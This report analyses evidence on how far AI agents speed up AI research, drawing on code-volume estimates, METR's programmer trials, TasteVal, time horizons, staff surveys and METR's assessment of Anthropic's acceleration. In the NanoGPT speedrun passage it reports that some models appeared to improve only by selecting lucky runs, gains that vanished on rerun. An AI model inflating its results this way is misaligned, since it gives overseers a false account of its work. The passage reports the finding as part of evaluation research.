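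Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The volume of code has also grown rapidly outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion sets of changes in 2025 and by the middle of 2026 was on course for about 14 billion a year. Programmers' productivity is unlikely to have risen fourteenfold over the same period.

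A large AI share of code is also inconclusive evidence of how much of the research work AI does. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend that long on it, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

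### What eight times as much code implies

In a note, Kwa (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR tries to estimate how much more productive researchers must be if they produce eight times as much code. This productivity uplift is the factor by which all researchers would have to speed up at everything they do to match the benefit of AI.

The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, this time to combine a researcher's code with the rest of the research work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. If coding took up a fraction $s$ of the time before AI, code output has risen by a factor $M$, and AI has not helped with anything else, then the uplift is

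$$
U=M^{s}
$$

Kwa assumes $s$ is one half, roughly the median guess among people who were asked. With $M = 8$, the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one. (It is a different quantity from the elasticity between compute and researchers, although the formula has the same form.) For other values of $\sigma$, and researchers who divide their time in the best way, the equations are

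$$
U=\left[s\,u^{\sigma-1}+(1-s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}},
\qquad
M=u^{\sigma}\,U^{1-\sigma}
$$

where $u$ is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows $u$, but with $M$ fixed at 8 the two equations determine both $u$ and the uplift:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
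| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes, because researchers reallocate their time when coding gets faster. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, they spend less time coding, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding becomes enormously faster. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa therefore prefers to measure the amount of code rather than how fast people write it.

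The answer is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is 4.3 if that share was 70 per cent, exactly 2 if it was one third, and 1.9 if it was 30 per cent. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but this relies on an informal guess at the share. Anthropic could replace the guess with a survey or its own records.

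The calculation also counts a new line of code as equal to an old one, although AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In an early-2025 trial with open-source developers, METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The ten developers who had tasks of both kinds wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times two quarters later, but AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and its style did not change much.

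AI may also be least helpful with the most important code. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and giving the high-stakes part a much smaller speed-up. If each part took half of coding time and Cobb-Douglas applies throughout, an eightfold increase could come from low-stakes coding that is 13.6 times faster and high-stakes coding that is only 2.4 times faster. The uplift would then be 2.4, or 1.9 after adding the correction for longer code.

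Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has almost no value, the useful increase is about 2.7-fold, not eightfold, and the uplift is 1.6. Kwa replies that researchers would not spend time on worthless code. If AI makes a job 25 times faster and somebody chooses to do it, the job must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the same amount of hand-written work on something important. But that minimum is too low to rule out Rush's estimate.

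Readers of the note also objected that much of Anthropic's new code may be for products rather than research. Such code could help the company win customers without contributing to the next model. The eightfold figure is also an average, so a few people who run many agents could account for a large part of it. An uplift between about 1.5 and 3 is therefore reasonable on the code evidence alone. It would be higher if agents also speed up the rest of the work, which Kwa's calculation leaves out.

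The share of unneeded lines in human and AI code is disputed, but it would be fairly easy to measure. Anthropic could take samples of each, ask a model to remove every line that isn't needed, and compare how much shorter the samples become. The value of the code is harder to establish, but researchers could at least record whether it went into a product, a training run or a tool that nobody used again.

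### Why the slowest step limits the whole

Speeding up one part of a job makes the remaining parts more important, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$
\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}
$$

If AI makes 80 per cent of a researcher's work ten times faster, the researcher finishes the whole job 3.6 times as fast. The other 20 per cent then takes up 71 per cent of the researcher's time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would go only 5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the other 20 per cent would help more, raising the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 5.6 times.

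The formula requires speedups, which Anthropic's index does not include. Suppose AI makes the 26 per cent of work that it leads ten times as fast and the 64 per cent on which it collaborates twice as fast, and does not affect the last 10 per cent. If these percentages are shares of the hours people would need without AI, research staff get through their work 2.2 times as fast. With the index still at 26 per cent, this would rise to only 2.4 times if AI did the work it leads instantly, but to 2.9 times if it made the collaborative work three times as fast.

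Anthropic has already run into such a limit, because engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so they spend more of their effort choosing among them. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' work.

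How much AI can speed up research in the long run depends on how much of the work people still do. Anthropic argues that choosing a direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and that most progress comes from trying things, finding what breaks and fixing it. If choosing a direction took 5 per cent of the original time and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster, even if AI never developed good judgement. But people may need longer to choose well among many more results, and if choosing took 20 per cent of the original time, the limit would be 5 times. A bad choice also wastes all the work that follows from it.

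Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs its tasks in the same proportions, which is too strict. If coding used to take half the time and the proportions were fixed, useful code could at most double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. But the amount of code at Anthropic rose eightfold. Either researchers now use more code in place of other work, for instance by building three versions of an idea instead of debating which to build, or much of the new code isn't needed.

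Even when researchers become much faster, compute can limit a laboratory's progress because they still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through staff productivity would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as roughly a fortyfold speed-up of labour, but guesses that about fivefold would be enough. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the fortyfold figure implies an output elasticity of labour of 0.19, and the fivefold figure implies 0.43. If researchers were 2.8 times as productive, as in the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, overall research would be 1.2 times as fast using Anthropic's estimate and 1.6 times as fast using Redwood's.

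## How much AI speeds up individual researchers

Timing people on similar work with and without AI is a more direct way to estimate uplift than counting lines of code. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, in the trial that also supplied Kwa's data on the length of AI-written code.

### METR's trials with programmers

The programmers worked on their own existing projects. They listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the programmers recorded how long each task took. If the programmers had chosen when to use AI, they would have used it for the tasks that suit it best, and it would have looked more helpful than it was.

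METR (2026) reports that programmers' tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but Kwa notes that the programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. A job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 minutes with AI but felt more like 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.5.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because coding agents were much weaker then and some of the programmers had little practice with AI. The mistaken impression still matters, because much of the later evidence is researchers' opinions about their own productivity.

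METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller, less mature projects. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original programmers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
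| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18 per cent cut in time is an uplift of about 1.2. Both new intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference. Only ten people agreed to return, and they may differ from those who didn't. Better tools therefore may not explain the whole change from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster.

### Why these trials became hard to run

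METR considers its new estimates unreliable, mostly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

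When programmers keep tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each, for a total of 80 hours. AI saves a tenth of the time on each short task and cuts each long one to 2 hours. The total falls to 40 hours, an uplift of 2. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10 per cent. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds for this reason. It adds that the bias is limited because the problem affects a minority of programmers and tasks.

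An uplift of 2 could be too high in this example, however, because without AI the programmer might never have spent 20 hours on either long task. Some participants told METR that they attempted different kinds of work once they had agents.

Agents also make working time hard to record. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes by hand and two hours with an agent, but the programmer spends only 20 minutes of those two hours giving instructions and checking the result, and does something else in between. Measured by elapsed time, AI has slowed the job down, though it has saved more than three quarters of the programmer's time. This problem would be worse inside an AI company. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

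A smaller problem was that some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to give up on the longest tasks, the ones they finish will make work without AI look faster than it is.

METR has considered several new designs. One would assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that nobody could hold back selected tasks. But even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up, and the result would be less precise. Another would give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would be somewhat less realistic. An AI company could overcome the recruitment problem by requiring its own staff to take part, but if the uplift is 2, researchers would get only half as much done on each day they worked without agents.

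### Can AI choose better experiments than an expert?

Tests that compare AI with people on fixed tasks are easier to run, but they measure how well AI does by itself, which is related to uplift yet different from it. An agent can save its user time even if it is worse than the user at every task, and it may save little time if it is better only at a narrow task that is rarely needed.

Most such tests involve writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead tests part of what AI researchers call research taste, which means picking good problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. TasteVal supplies the problem and tests the other two skills.

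The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Because the coding agent is the same in every run, differences in results should come from the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

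Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published the instructions for another that they did not use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, but all nine languages count equally in the final score. The researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the German, and which of these questions to test first.

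For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

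The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best available models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

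The human baseline is the best of three people on average, while a model's figure is an average over six runs, so Opus 5.5 would probably beat a typical expert by more. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the chip and the coding agent, while an expert's cost $9,123. Some of that difference could be spent on getting better results. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its costs by 53 per cent, though the gain was so uncertain that there may have been no improvement.

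But the quality of the final result after 40 hours has improved much more slowly than the multiplier. The margin by which each model's final score beat a deliberately weak solution, relative to the expert's margin, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, which is still valuable to a company that is short of compute, but the slower improvement in final results is less encouraging for anyone hoping for discoveries that the experts would have missed.

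To look for such discoveries, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final solutions by originality. It found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. This may be due more to the tasks than to the models, because none of the experts' solutions contained a new component either. Forty chip-hours on a well-defined problem is probably enough to combine and adjust known ideas but too little to invent a new one.

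### What changes when the goal is unclear

In most frontier research, nobody has a quick and reliable score for whether an idea worked. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore withheld the scoring method on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had never tried the harder versions, so 0.54 and 0.06 are lower bounds on how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

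When the models had no test, they built their own, with mixed success. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a trustworthy test is a large part of research, and the ordinary TasteVal tasks leave it out.

The models were also worse than the experts at recognising chance results. Training the same small model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring this variation and later ignored any gain within it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

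TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by testing whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than guessing. The researchers could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones turned out better.

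*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that frontier agents perform poorly at open-ended research, and treats this as an unresolved bottleneck. It leaves open whether AI progress depends on removing that bottleneck. If most improvements come from well-defined problems that a person has chosen, agents could speed up research a great deal without being good at open-ended work.

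### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which Kwa and others introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

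The tasks soon became too easy for the best models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), people could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even an expanded set was nearly useless for telling the best models apart. In November 2026 METR reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

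An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. If a person has to do the failed tasks by hand, delegating tasks of that length saves at most half the work, so the uplift on them is at most 2, even before counting the time spent on instructions and checking. This limit holds for any horizon, and a model with a 20-hour horizon would not make researchers anywhere near 20 times as productive. Gains are larger on shorter tasks, where agents fail less often. A longer horizon raises uplift mainly by making more of a researcher's work short relative to the horizon.

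Agents also do much worse on the jobs researchers give them than on benchmark tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour jobs without help, which suggests a 50 per cent time horizon of roughly two or three hours. Months earlier, the best models were already almost too capable for METR's tasks to measure, although some of those tasks take longer than that.

Some of the gap between the two measurements is an artefact. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each job would take a person, whereas METR used actual timings. OpenAI's researchers may also correct an agent that would eventually have succeeded alone, and the job then no longer counts as unaided. But the tasks also differ, since METR's come with complete instructions and a definite way to check the answer, while a researcher's request may be two sentences long and assume knowledge of last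 month's failed experiments. TasteVal rates its own tasks at an average of 7.5 on a METR scale of 16 features that make tasks messy, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. It acknowledges that the features its tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

### What people and agents achieve with the same money

Time horizons don't measure cost, and they count each task only as passed or failed. Much AI research consists of making something a little faster or cheaper, where there is always room for improvement. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an agent would make the same progress on a problem. With a smaller budget the agent would make more progress, and with a larger one the person would.

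METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. METR started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Two frequent contributors told METR how long their improvements had taken, which implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent of speed. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

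METR then let several models work on the same problem alone, and spent more than $10,000 on the runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions, because the models had been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2 per cent, or one second off the record. METR concluded that agents working alone did not yet have a dramatic effect on progress in this contest. The result is from mid-2026, and newer models would presumably do better.

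Running a $3,000 agent ten times doesn't produce ten times the improvement. According to METR, this is because each kind of agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. The first run finds the easy ones, leaving little for a second run by the same model. People work more slowly but keep finding new improvements, so they overtake the agent once the budget is large enough. An agent that never fell behind people in this way, on any part of AI research, would have automated the field by many definitions.

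The estimates of human cost are rough because they depend heavily on two people's memories. They also cover only labour, whereas experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, so the comparison may make the agents look too expensive. METR expects the ranking of models to hold despite such errors. The method deliberately leaves out people and agents working together, which is how AI companies mostly use agents. A person could leave the cheap improvements to an agent, discard runs that did well only by luck and spend the time saved on harder ideas.

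### What researchers think of their own uplift

Surveys of researchers cover the whole job, including the parts that no test captures. In March 2026 the median Anthropic employee in an internal survey reported getting four times as much done with AI. METR's own survey, of a wider range of engineers and researchers, gave a figure of about 2. Both organisations urge caution about their numbers.

One reason is that "four times as much" can mean different things to people who are equally honest. Take a researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else. AI makes coding eight times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, and the researcher still divides the week in the same way. There are at least three reasonable ways to express the gain:

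| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could you do your old week's work? | 40 hours ÷ (2.5 + 20) | 1.8 |
| How long would this week's work have taken without AI? | (160 + 20) ÷ 40 hours | 4.5 |
| How much more is this week's work worth (Cobb-Douglas)? | square root of 8 | 2.8 |

The second question is perhaps the most natural one to answer from memory, because a researcher can look at finished work and imagine doing it by hand. It also gives the highest figure, because it counts the full time it would take to write all the code by hand, including many pieces that nobody would have thought worth that time. A researcher who reports 4 could therefore have a real uplift well under 3.

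The answers would be further off if people still misjudge AI as much as the programmers did in 2025. Dividing 4 by the same factor of 1.5 gives 2.7. The error may have changed since then, though. People have had more practice, but they also run several agents at once, which makes it harder to notice where the time goes.

One check is Kwa's calculation from the amount of code, which gave an uplift of 2.8 on the assumption that AI helps only with coding. For the same formula to give 4, AI would also have to make all other work twice as fast, including thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments. That seems unlikely with the models of early 2026, although agents do help with some of this work, such as analysing data.

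Surveys that ask about a model's abilities rather than staff productivity have similar weaknesses. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its view that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. METR said the survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

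METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and prepared a second version of its review to cover the changes. METR's broader criticism was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could automate research, when AI could speed up research considerably long before it could do all of it. This criticism would apply even if the survey were perfect.

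A later survey, about Claude Mythos Preview, had only 18 respondents. Four of them (22 per cent) thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With a sample that small, the statistical range runs from about 9 to 45 per cent. A company with thousands of employees could easily narrow that range by surveying more of them.

OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. This is a good way to ask, because people have a clearer idea of what a colleague contributes than of what "four times as productive" means.

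If 60 per cent of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without them, the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. It would be higher if respondents expected the smaller team to do more than the full team, and lower if they imagined losing their least useful colleagues. Large teams also duplicate some of their work. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, losing 40 per cent of the team would reduce output by 23 per cent, and an uplift of 1.3 would make up for the loss.

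OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop", or careless AI-generated work. Surveys of individual productivity can miss the time that other people lose to it. An engineer who submits three times as much code will feel three times as productive, but doesn't see the time colleagues lose reviewing that code or building on an analysis that mistook noise for a result. Even so, the general impression at OpenAI in September was that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

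This evidence fits a speedup of about 1.5 to 3 times, the range suggested by code output, better than it fits the fourfold figure, although the models have improved since the middle of 2026. The upper part of the range relies on code counts and self-reports, and neither excludes work of little value.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Because researchers still have to wait for experiments, research speeds up by less than they do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a simple formula for this. Kwa uses it to reconcile the uplift estimated from code with Anthropic's lower estimate of its overall speed-up:

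$$
\text{research speed-up}=U^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}
$$

Here $U$ is the uplift of the staff and $C$ is the factor by which compute has grown. This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with an output elasticity of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With no extra compute, an uplift of 4 makes research about 2.1 times as fast ($4^{0.55}$), and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5.

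This only partly explains how employees could report a fourfold gain while Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, because a factor of 2.1 is already more than double. Either the staff overestimated their gain or labour matters less than Greenblatt assumes.

The output elasticity of labour could plausibly be 0.33, if Ho and Whitfill's estimate of spending at AI companies is a good guide, or 0.19, if Anthropic is right about how much extra productivity it would need. Greenblatt's value may be higher partly because it applies to researchers who each work faster, rather than to a larger number of researchers who might duplicate one another's work. The table shows how much research speeds up under each of the three values, with compute held fixed.

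| Uplift of staff | Labour elasticity 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is one, which nobody has established. With Greenblatt's weights, a fourfold uplift would speed up research by a factor of 1.7 if the elasticity were 0.5, and by a factor of 2.4 if it were 2. For an uplift of this size, the elasticity matters less than the weight on labour.

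Kwa puts growth in compute at threefold a year, which on Greenblatt's exponents raises research speed by a factor of 1.6 annually. At that rate, about eighteen months of compute growth would speed up research as much as a fourfold uplift in staff productivity.

If choosing experiments with Opus 5.5 let a company get 2.3 times as much from all of its experiment compute as its own researchers do, the effect would be like having 2.3 times the chips, and research would go about 1.5 times as fast. Any time staff save by writing code faster would add to this. But TasteVal's tasks use one chip and have clear goals, and a company's own researchers already use AI to plan their experiments, so the practical gain is probably a good deal smaller.

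## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

If agents have made research faster, AI models should now be improving faster than they used to. Checking this requires a measure of capability that works for both old and new models, and a company willing to show what its newest models can do. The acceleration is the current rate of improvement divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. An acceleration of 2 means one year now brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period.

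### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the study. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

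The data also covered pre-training, reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.)

METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, but it did learn when each one became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment. Release dates are a poor guide to when a company gained a capability, because a model can help with research before customers see it, and some models never reach customers.

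Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, such as most bug fixes, which have clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade. It does not cover work such as deciding what to research next year.

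Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting details that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

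METR published a chart of capability scores that includes several unnamed internal models, so outsiders can check part of the case that AI progress has sped up, but much less of the case about what caused it. Even the redacted evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

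### How the capability index works

METR's chart uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. The index avoids this by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. In Epoch's original version, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

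$$
\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}
$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model should get half marks on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The statistician looks for the values that best reproduce all the actual scores. An old model and a new one don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as models in between link the tests together.

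In METR's main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

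The assumption matters so much because a capability point has no natural size, and the scores alone can't establish which scale is right. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. With an acceleration of 1.9, the earlier trend would be about 15 points a year. But if the scale is stretched at the top, so that a recent point represents 0.6 times as much progress as an older one, the acceleration is 1.1, and if a recent point represents 1.5 times as much, it is 2.9.

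The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other companies could be misleading.

### A faster trend or one large jump

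The higher average rate could also come from one unusually good model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above its predecessors. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier document Anthropic published with one of its models.

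A jump combined with a smaller change in the trend is harder to rule out. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the scores quite well. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the new trend would add about 25, and a 4-point jump would account for the rest of a 29-point year.

dprkay also tried starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available inside the company, since researchers need time to learn to use a new model. The trend then became 1.69 times as steep. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. There are few models to fit and their scores are uncertain, so dprkay accepts that the apparent pattern may be noise.

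If a company gets a jump by training a much larger model, it has to train an even larger one to get another. Faster research should keep the trend steep without ever-larger models. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which is evidence against model size being the whole explanation. Mythos could still have been large for its time if Anthropic trained the models released around it with less compute than usual.

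### Other companies sped up earlier

Progress across the industry had already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. The growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

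The size of the acceleration depends on the test. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures but not in WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work, which may be why progress on WeirdML continued at a constant rate.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page started in 2024 and still in use, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) attributes the 2024 acceleration mainly to OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast and it overtook the other companies, so its trend became the trend of the best models anywhere. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did originally. nostalgebraist therefore suggests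 that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year or more later.

METR's choice of baseline makes this objection more serious. The earlier period in its comparison starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the industry's trend became steeper but before Anthropic sped up. Part of the factor of 1.9 could therefore be Anthropic catching up, which might also help explain why the estimate is lower when METR includes other developers.

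OpenAI's faster trend also lasted well over a year, and it began when agents were too weak to do much research. This weakens the argument that AI must be responsible for the faster pace because that pace has lasted a year.

Nostalgebraist's explanation also has problems. Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in how heavily it used the method. METR saw how much compute Anthropic devoted to training in each domain, which is the right evidence for testing this. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason progress was still fast in October 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

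Totals that combine companies can mislead in the same way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company grows any faster.

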